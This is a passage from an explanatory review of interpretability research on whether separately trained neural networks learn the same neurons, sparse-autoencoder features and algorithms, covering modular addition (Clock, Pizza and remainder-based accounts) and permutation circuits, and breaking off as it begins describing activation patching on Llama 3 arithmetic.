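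Most universal neurons have an obvious function. Many respond to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma in the previous token, to certain positions in the text, or to places in Canada or Japan. Some are easier to understand by their effect. One raises the scores of all numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and another makes the model less certain of its prediction without changing which token comes first. Universal neurons are also active less often than other neurons and have larger weights.

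One percent is low, given that the copies had the same architecture and data, but the figure covers only neurons with a single close counterpart. If each network spreads a feature over several neurons in its own way, the feature can recur even though none of the neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis for most purposes. They also found a similarity between the copies that one-to-one matching misses. In all five, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens become more common from about halfway through the network, until neurons that lower such scores outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

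A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced universal neurons through training in five models. They appear early and grow in number, especially in the deeper layers, and more than 80 percent of those found at one stage are still universal at the next. Removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse, but they also tend to have large weights, which may explain some of the damage.

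*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared development on a larger scale. For four seeds of a small model, it mapped tokens according to how the model's components responded to them. The maps had the same overall shape, including a separate "fin" of spacing tokens, but the fin developed differently across runs. A group of tokens split off from the main body during training in only two of the four runs.

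### Sparse autoencoder features

If the neuron is the wrong unit, the natural next candidate is a direction in the activity. The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder consists of such directions. For an activity vector h, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc computes how strongly each feature is present, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. In the TopK variant, σ keeps only the k largest strengths. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that remain so that ĥ is close to h.

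*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used such dictionaries to compare language models. It paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar tokens, then tested whether the paired features' directions had the same arrangement in both models. For middle layers of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a score that allows flexible linear transformations between the spaces was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter score, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.195, against almost zero for random pairs. Comparisons of whole representations show a similar gap, with neighbours matching better across models than distances do.

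Groups of features with related meanings also matched well. Between two small Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83 on the more lenient measure and features for countries scored 0.72. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score for countries was only 0.39, which was not clearly better than random pairing.

These scores describe a minority of the feature pairs, because Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs whose strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20 percent of pairs remained, and only 7 percent for two Llama models. They found that features which respond to the same words also have similar relations to one another. This result doesn't show whether the features in the discarded pairs have no counterparts or the method failed to find them.

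### Disagreement that comes from the measuring tool

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that the method can find different features even when applied twice to the same network. They trained two autoencoders on the network's activity, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

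Only 42 percent of features were shared between autoencoders for Pythia-160M, which had about 32,000 features, and 30 percent between those for Llama 3 8B, which had 131,000. The overlap rose with more training and fell with a larger dictionary. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were still meaningful, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

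Both autoencoders use activations from the same network, so none of this disagreement can come from the network. The disagreement also limits what comparing two networks can show. If separate dictionaries for one network share 42 percent of their features, a 42 percent overlap between dictionaries for two networks is not evidence that the networks differ.

The tool can also create false agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed, so earlier reports of matching features in neighbouring layers are probably due partly to the shared seed. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had found training robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results to smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder.

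In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a similar direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. The table compares three types of autoencoder with 16,384 features each. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always guessing the average activity.

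| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

Every row uses the same network and layer, so the choice of autoencoder alone changes the stable share from about half to three quarters. The most stable type also gives the least accurate reconstruction.

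Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. Removing the unstable ones changed the model's predictions much less, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features respond mostly to surface details such as fragments of words, while stable features more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles.

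Unstable features do not recur individually, but the space they span together does. Suppose a network places the twelve months on a circle in a plane. One autoencoder's dictionary might cover the circle with three directions, pointing at January, May and September. Another might use March, July and November, which works equally well. Every direction in one dictionary is then at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so none match at the 0.7 threshold even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

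Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with known features. They placed 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to make them unstable, but it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

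Stability depends on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stable features disappeared. Automatic methods still produced convincing descriptions of this network's features, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may not correspond to anything the network has learned.

### Features that match after a rotation

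Separately trained networks also differ in their coordinates. In an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons have a special status. Barez and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no such operation. The next weights can undo a rotation of the stream, as in the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues studied, so the task doesn't determine which way the axes point.

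McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how much this matters with nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others. From the third layer on, its explained variance was negative, meaning that its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average. McCann then fitted a rotation R between two copies from a single batch of text:

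R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖

A₁ and A₂ contain the two copies' activity for the same tokens. After this rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotation looks random, with the copies' axes no better aligned than they would be by chance. The squared distance of a rotation R from "no rotation" is 2d − 2·trace(R), where d is the number of dimensions, and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. With d = 512, the expected distance is √1024 = 32, and McCann measured 31.99.

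McCann concludes that the copies have the same features up to a rotation, but the reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a tiny transformer trained on sequences of brackets, McCann found that an autoencoder could also reconstruct random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation therefore shows mainly that activity in the two copies has a similar mean and covariance. A stricter test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two copies rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation, and depending on the layer, 15 to 51 percent of features exceeded 0.5. The rotation removes much of the mismatch, but many features are still active on different tokens in the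 two copies.

McCann also found that, before any rotation, features from dictionaries trained on different copies already matched closely by decoder direction, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9 in most layers. This is puzzling, because most directions should have no close match if the axes of the copies really are randomly rotated. One possible explanation is that autoencoders with the same starting weights can remain similar whatever they are trained on, a problem Paulo and Belrose found in Gemma Scope. McCann concludes that matching decoder directions are not enough, and that one must also check whether a dictionary works on the other network.

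*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary on four language models together, which avoids having to match separate dictionaries. Of 90 features checked, 88 received the same description in all four models, and the other two agreed in part. When the researchers added a feature to each model's activity, it tended to promote some of the same tokens in all four, whereas mismatched features had no promoted tokens in common. Some features therefore have both the same trigger and a similar effect in several models. The 90 features were selected as candidates for sharing, so 88 out of 90 is not an estimate for everything the models represent. The features also remained shared on text outside the dictionary's training data, but all four models learned from human writing, which may explain the agreement.

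### What depends on the task and what on the model

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tried to separate the sources of agreement by crossing two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with two programming languages, Python and Rust. Programming languages suit this purpose because their grammar provides a fixed list of concepts, here 58 for Python and 57 for Rust.

For each concept, such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 varied prompts that contain a real loop and 50 that contain the word "for" elsewhere, for instance in a comment. A is the set of neurons active on every prompt of the first kind, and B is the set active on every prompt of the second kind. The fraction of A that is not in B measures how much of the response is specific to the concept rather than the word. If 200 neurons are active on every loop prompt and 150 of them are also active on every prompt with only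 the word, the fraction is 0.25.

Concepts with a high fraction in one model tended to have a high fraction in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But in both languages, concept-specific activity peaked in different layers, around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. For simple keywords such as "import" and "break", Qwen also showed an early burst of active neurons that DeepSeek lacked. In both models, the fraction was two to three times as high for Rust concepts as for Python concepts.

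Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own machinery, while the model determines where that machinery sits and how it builds up. The two models agree moderately on how much dedicated activity each concept gets, but this doesn't show that their neurons compute the same thing. With only two models, it's also unclear whether the differences come from architecture, training data or the seed. The evidence that these neurons matter is narrower still, because Wilam removed them only in Qwen and only for Python. For four of seven concepts, this clearly hurt predictions about the concept more than removing random neurons did. Two results were marginal, and for "break" removing random neurons had the larger effect.

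### Which tools carry over to another model

The concepts found in one model are a reasonable guide to what to look for in another, but neuron and layer numbers don't transfer between models. For example, someone who located a concept in layer 18 of Qwen and then removed neurons from layer 18 of DeepSeek would be more than ten layers too late.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's activity. Wilam trained probes on Qwen to recognise 24 Python concepts, and they were at least 97.6 percent accurate at all 28 layers. The choice of layer may therefore matter less for detecting a concept than for changing how the model handles it. A probe's weights correspond to a particular direction in one model's activity, so they should be of little use in another model that represents the concept along a different direction, unless one first translates the activity or retrains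 the probe.

Steering vectors have the same weakness. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, for example to make its text more positive. McCann built three on one copy of Pythia-70m, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other copies. They altered the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's, which suggests that they disrupted those copies instead of having the intended effect. McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it on another copy. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they show that unrotated vectors fail without showing that rotation fixes the problem.

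A shared dictionary needs no separate translation, and *SharedSAE* reports that some of its features can steer several models. Features for geology and for text in capital letters steered all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not steer any model at any strength, so a feature can recur in every model as a detector and still be useless for steering. The strength also needs adjusting, although the three models with equally long activity vectors responded to about the same strengths.

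Tools carry over more easily between versions of one model. McCann cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on a base model needed only light further training to work on its chat version. But tools can transfer poorly across a long training run. An autoencoder trained on Pythia-70m after 3,000 steps had an explained variance of −0.86 on the same model after 143,000 steps, and a rotation raised this to 0.73. A monitoring tool built early in training would therefore need refitting later.

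A procedure for finding a direction in one model often works in others, even when the directions it finds have different numerical values and don't transfer between models. Lan and colleagues mention work by Arditi and colleagues, who found steering vectors for the refusal of harmful requests in 13 different models.

The effect of removing a component is harder to predict from one network to another. McCann trained five copies of the bracket network that gave almost the same answers and whose activity matched closely after a rotation. In each copy, McCann disabled each of ten components and measured how much the error rose. The increases in the first copy correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, so even in a network this small, a component's importance in one copy is only a rough guide to its importance in another.

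## When two networks run the same algorithm: modular addition

Matching neurons or directions across two networks does not show whether the networks reach their answers by the same steps. To find that out, researchers study networks small enough to explain completely, and the task they know best is modular addition. This is addition on a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. For a modulus n, the answer c to a + b is the remainder that the sum leaves after division by n:

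c = (a + b) mod n

Several of the experiments use n = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 different questions. The networks have one to four layers, and after training they answer nearly every question correctly, including those held back from training. Many of them memorise their examples first and generalise much later, a delay known as grokking. Even for this task, researchers have published several accounts of what the networks do, and they disagree about whether these accounts describe different algorithms or the same one.

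### Numbers on a circle

Most of the accounts begin with the same observation, that the network turns each number into an angle. At frequency f, the number a sits at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πf/n

With n = 12 and f = 1, the numbers lie 30 degrees apart in their usual order, as on a clock face. With f = 5, consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart, but each of the twelve still has its own place. A trained network typically uses several frequencies, each with its own group of neurons. A circle suits the task because a full turn leads back to the start, as counting n steps does.

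### The Clock and the Pizza

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer could use such circles. If a and b are angles, the network has to add the angles, and trigonometry provides the rule:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Each product on the right combines a quantity that depends on a with one that depends on b. Attention can supply such products, because an attention head multiplies the values it moves by weights that also depend on the input. The network then scores every candidate answer c by comparing its angle with the angle of the sum:

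score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They also trained a transformer with constant attention, which can add the two input vectors but cannot multiply them before the MLP. It still learned the task, using a method they called the Pizza algorithm.

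The Pizza algorithm starts from the average of the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The average lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The region closer to that line than to any other consists of two opposite slices, hence the name. Doubling the angle of the average makes the two slices coincide and recovers the angle of the sum. The score is then

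score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The table shows the calculation for 9 + 5 on a twelve-hour clock with f = 1, where 9 has an angle of 270 degrees and 5 has an angle of 150 degrees.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Points for 9 and 5 | (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) | (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) |
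| Combined point | (0.5, 0.87), from the angle-sum rule | (−0.43, −0.25), the average |
| Angle of the combined point | 60° | 210°, which doubles to 420°, or 60° |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of the answer 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of the answers 1 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Both methods give 2, since 2 is at 60 degrees, but its lead is smaller under the Pizza score. The Pizza algorithm fails for 10 + 4 because the two numbers lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle and every answer scores 0. The Clock algorithm still gives 2.

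If n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Additional frequencies help with these, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is nearly at the same point at twice that frequency. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's input to a single circle, it answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4 percent correctly, while a Clock network with three circles answered all of them correctly.

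Doubling an angle sounds hard for neurons that only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero (a function called ReLU). Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how they do it. Each neuron has an input phase φ, which determines the direction of the average that activates it most. Its output weights have almost exactly twice that phase. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

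∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. Yip and colleagues worked this out on one network and confirmed it on another 150.

### Why the Pizza counted against universality

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza algorithm, whose score depends on that difference. It was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to the vectors for a and b affect a score. It was 99 percent for the Pizza network and 33 percent for the Clock network.

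They then varied the attention strength from that of one design to that of the other and found that the networks switched abruptly between algorithms. The switch also depended on the width of the network. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves instead of circles.

The frequencies differ from one run to the next, which was already evidence against strong universality. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) later explained why this happens in two-layer networks that add their inputs. Each neuron's random starting weights contain several frequencies. During training, the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others, so the random seed determines which frequency each neuron learns.

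The Pizza algorithm also cast doubt on weak universality. The networks had the same training data, gave the same answers and differed only slightly in design, but they seemed to use different algorithms. If this happens even for a task as simple as addition on a clock face, a researcher who explains one language model has little reason to expect the same algorithm in another.

### The dispute over permutations

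A similar disagreement arose over a second task, combining permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, such as five cards in a row. Five cards have 120 permutations, and doing one after another has the same result as a single permutation from that set. Modular addition has the same kind of structure, which mathematicians call a group, so one explanation might cover both tasks.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed one. A network that has to combine two permutations turns each into a matrix, a square table of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation of the group, which is a different thing from a network's representation of an input. The score of a candidate c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

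M(a) · M(b) · M(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, two of the six available sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the scores, and discarding the rest improved the predictions. Across 50 seeds, however, the networks differed in which sets they used and how many. The researchers concluded that the general method was universal but its details were not.

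Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation uses cosets. The permutations that don't move the card in place 5 form a subgroup, since doing two of them in a row doesn't move it either. Following each of them with a swap of the cards in places 1 and 5 gives a coset, which contains every permutation that moves the card in place 5 to place 1.

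One of their example neurons tests whether the combined permutation belongs to this coset:

1. The permutation applied first contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it moves the card in place 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
2. The permutation applied second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the card it moves to place 1 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.
3. The two contributions cancel exactly when the first permutation puts the card where the second one picks it up.

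The neuron outputs only positive totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative ones. If both output zero, the card has gone from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting and finishing place, and together their results identify any of the 120 permutations. Other neurons used other subgroups, and every network had at least two neurons that tracked whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in a setting this simple.

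The two accounts partly overlap. A permutation of five cards can be written as a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if the card in place j moves to place i, and a 0 everywhere else. The 25 entries of this matrix are the answers to the 25 coset questions. Apart from a constant part, the matrix is also the "standard" representation that dominated the main network of Chughtai and colleagues. Researchers can therefore interpret the same weights as matrices or as cosets. The accounts still disagree about the calculation. Matrix multiplication checks every intermediate place separately and adds up the results, while the coset neuron compares two numbers to see if they cancel. Showing that the matrices explain most of the variation in the scores does not settle which calculation a network performs.

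Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, described a third kind of circuit, the "ρ-set circuit". He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. They proved that, for every finite group, training almost surely leads each neuron to a single representation that does not split into smaller ones (together with its mirror image, if the two differ). This supports describing the networks in terms of matrices but does not rule out cosets, because the card-tracking neuron also uses a single representation. The proof assumes that the network trains on the complete table of answers, and the networks in the dispute use ReLU instead of squaring.

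### The approximate remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits all use the same algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then the remainders after division by those factors determine any whole number below n.

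Take n = 91 = 7 × 13 and the sum 60 + 41. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave 4 and 6, which add up to 10 and so leave 3. Divided by 13, they leave 8 and 2, which add up to 10. The answer must then appear in both of these lists:

- remainder 3 after division by 7: 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 and so on
- remainder 10 after division by 13: 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75, 88

Only 10 is in both lists, and 101 − 91 = 10. Neither list alone gives the answer, but each rules out most candidates. Each list is also a coset, because one contains all the numbers that differ from 10 by a multiple of 7, and the other all those that differ from it by a multiple of 13.

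A neuron can represent such a list with a cosine. For n = 66 and f = 11, the value cos(2π · 11a/66) equals cos(2πa/6), so it depends only on the remainder of a after division by 6. It is 1 at every multiple of 6. For n = 67, which is prime, no frequency gives exact cosets, but frequency 11 comes close. The cosine is 1 at a = 0, 0.996 at 6, 0.982 at 12 and 0.961 at 18, and it keeps falling with further steps of 6. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers reached by such steps an approximate coset. In the approximate version of the theorem, each frequency gives higher scores to an approximate coset that contains the answer, and the network adds up the scores from all frequencies. Only the right answer gets the highest score from every frequency.

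They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and scores each candidate by the sum of m cosines. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. For a modulus a thousand times larger, the right side is 10.3, so eleven are enough. The number needed grows only logarithmically with n, much like the number of factors in the exact theorem.

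The number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same way for prime and composite moduli. The exception is networks that have a single hidden layer and receive each number as a raw label instead of a learned vector. These use all the available frequencies, or 29 when n = 59. Adding a layer or learned input vectors reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

On this account, the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ only in how they carry out the plan, just as two programs can run the same search procedure with different data structures. Other researchers have accepted this account. For example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes it as having unified all known algorithms for modular addition.

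### Discs, tori and the missing Clock

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, went further and argued that the two transformers do not differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described. It compared four designs with n = 59. Two were the transformers with constant and trainable attention, which were thought to learn the Pizza and the Clock respectively. The other two had no attention. One added the vectors for a and b, and the other concatenated them (placed them end to end).

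They started from an earlier finding that neurons in the first layer, before the ReLU, nearly always compute

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If φ = ψ for every neuron of a given frequency, then the whole group's activity depends on just two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's average (apart from the factor ½), and over all pairs of numbers they fill a disc. If the two shifts are unrelated, the activity depends on four quantities, the cosine and sine of each angle separately. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, on which each input has its own direction of travel.

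The Clock algorithm would require a third shape, a circle whose points depend only on a + b. Adding a function of a to a function of b cannot produce this circle, because the angle-sum rule multiplies functions of a by functions of b.

To see which shape occurs, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. In the two transformers and the network with added inputs, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation within a frequency group, as expected for a disc. One of these three networks was the one Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In the network with concatenated inputs, the variation was spread about equally over four directions, as expected for a torus.

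Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers (a, b) activated each neuron most. In three designs, a was mostly close to b, while in the concatenated design the pairs were spread widely. By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the two transformers' distributions were about five times closer to each other than either was to the concatenated design's. They concluded that the Clock circuit, although possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

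The paper's own data are good evidence that first-layer activity is not mainly Clock-like, but much weaker evidence that the two transformers are the same in every respect. On average, gradient symmetricity still differs strongly between them, although individual networks overlap. A few neurons in networks with trainable attention contain the term that the Clock algorithm needs, which suggests that attention performs a little of the multiplication. Circles that depend on a + b also appear, but in later layers and in the output scores.

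Whether a network counts as a Clock also depends on whether one examines its output or its first layer. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, using many different learning rules (ways of converting errors into weight changes). Every rule that led to generalisation produced Clock-type scores, with a distance irrelevance above 0.97, and none produced the Pizza pattern. The networks used concatenated inputs, the design that forms a torus, which explains the apparent conflict with what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found. A torus has no weak point at its centre where opposite numbers collapse, so the scores hardly depend on a − b. These networks have the output that defines the Clock but lack the circle in the first layer.

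Sager and colleagues also showed that it is easy to misidentify an algorithm. They generated artificial scores from the Clock and Pizza formulas, then fitted each formula to the other's scores. Each explained 81 percent of the variation in the other's scores, so an 81 percent fit is no evidence for either formula. A better test is whether adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improves the fit. Adding it explained another 19 percentage points of the variation in artificial Pizza scores, but at most about 0.1 points for the networks in their main comparison.

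### A discovery or a loose description

The answer to whether two of these networks are the same changes with the level of detail.

| What one compares | Do successful networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The task | Yes, by definition |
| The general plan: cosines at several frequencies, added up | Nearly always |
| The shape of first-layer activity | Depends on how the inputs are combined |
| Whether scores depend on a − b | Depends on the design, with overlap between designs |
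| Which frequencies they use | Varies with the seed |
| How many neurons take part | Depends on the learning rule |

The networks are guaranteed to agree at the top of the table, but they agree on little at the bottom. The approximate remainder account belongs in the second row, so a sceptic can say that McCracken and colleagues found universality by moving up the table until the differences between networks disappeared.

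Their own proof supports this. They define an approximate coset so broadly that it can include any number of steps around the circle, and they acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies the theorem that neurons activate on approximate cosets. In the example with n = 67, the neuron is active on 33 of the 67 numbers, which is a very loose remainder class. The theorem therefore adds little to the observation that the neurons compute cosines. The calculation of how many frequencies are needed does not use cosets either, and would hold for any network that adds cosines at random frequencies.

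The appendix to *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) also warns that a network may separate inputs into cosets without following the exact rule that the cosets suggest. McCracken and colleagues also compare their account with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry this out. They place their account at the level of the problem, although they call it an algorithm. If it belonged at that level, agreement between networks would be trivial.

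In its defence, the plan could have turned out to be wrong. The task does not force a network to use cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that these cosines, called Fourier features, can solve modular addition, but training need not find them. Zhong and colleagues found some networks without circles. McCracken and colleagues tested the plan over a wide range of depths and training settings by replacing neurons with the cosines that fitted them best. In most cases the networks kept their full accuracy, which would not have happened if the plan were loose enough to fit anything.

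One result also specifically supports the remainder idea. For n = 66, networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus and so give exact cosets. A description based only on cosines doesn't explain that preference. The support is limited because networks with composite moduli often learned only one such frequency alongside several others, and McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between neurons with these frequencies and neurons with other frequencies.

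The unification's discovery is that networks with quite different designs nearly always solve modular addition by adding cosines at a limited set of frequencies. Calling this an approximate Chinese remainder theorem is a helpful interpretation, but the experiments would look much the same without it. The result supports weak universality if this plan counts as the algorithm. By Sun and Toneva's stricter test, the Clock and the Pizza remain different algorithms because they produce different scores for the same inputs, so a network that implements one does not implement the other.

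The right level of description depends on what one wants to predict. The general plan is enough to know what to look for in a new network, but not to predict which sums are at risk if most of the frequencies are lost. The Pizza formula can be used to predict these sums, which are those of pairs that lie nearly opposite each other. Someone who wants to shrink a network needs to know about individual neurons. In networks with 256 neurons, Sager and colleagues obtained the same cosines from about 154 effective neurons under one learning rule and about 254 under a modified one. The networks with larger circuits performed better when neurons were deleted at random, and those with smaller circuits later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

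Yip and colleagues offer a test of whether a description at any level is informative. A good explanation of a component should let us prove bounds on its output without running it on every input. Their account of the Pizza network's MLP passes because they can bound the integral's error from the weights alone, in time proportional to the number of weights. A list of what the MLP does for each of the 3,481 pairs would fail because it would save no computation. A vague description would also fail, even if it were true of every network.

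Modular addition also makes it hard to distinguish a general procedure from a bag of heuristics. A single frequency narrows down the answer without determining it, much as the rules about last digits and remainders did for 226 − 68, and one circle alone gave the Pizza network only a third of the answers. Several of these partial rules add up to a complete method here because the network has inputs only for the n numbers, so there are no larger numbers on which the rules could fail. Ordinary addition, which language models have to perform, has no limit on the size of the numbers.

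## Domain-specific heuristics in language models' arithmetic

Because numbers can be of any length, ordinary arithmetic is a better test than modular addition of whether a network has a general procedure. A formula helps to distinguish such a procedure from memorisation and from a bag of heuristics. Suppose that rule i applies to a set of problems Aᵢ and adds an amount sᵢ to the scores of a set of answers Bᵢ. For a given problem, the score of answer c is then

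score(c) = Σ sᵢ, over all rules i with the problem in Aᵢ and c in Bᵢ

In a memorised table, each Aᵢ contains one problem and each Bᵢ contains its answer. In a bag of heuristics, both sets are large but have simple descriptions, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer lies between 150 and 180". A general algorithm is a finite list of instructions that works for numbers of any length, usually by passing intermediate results, such as a carry, from one step to the next.

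Researchers disagree about how to recognise a heuristic inside a real model. Nikankin and colleagues start from the neurons and look for a simple condition that describes when each one is active. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) starts from the task. A model asked whether 900 metres is longer than 3 kilometres might compare only the numbers, compare only the units, or convert the quantities correctly. Researchers can list such candidates in advance and measure which one best predicts the model's answers. This method compares rival explanations directly, but only those that researchers have thought of.

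### How Llama 3 gets from 226 − 68 to 158

Nikankin and colleagues studied four language models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had received special training in arithmetic. Each represents whole numbers up to some limit as single tokens, so it produces any answer within that limit in one step. The limit is about 1,000 for Llama 3 8B, the source of the figures below.

To find the components that matter, they used activation patching, which works as follows for "226 − 68 =":

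1. Run the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the activity of every component.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the activity of one attention head or MLP with the stored activity.
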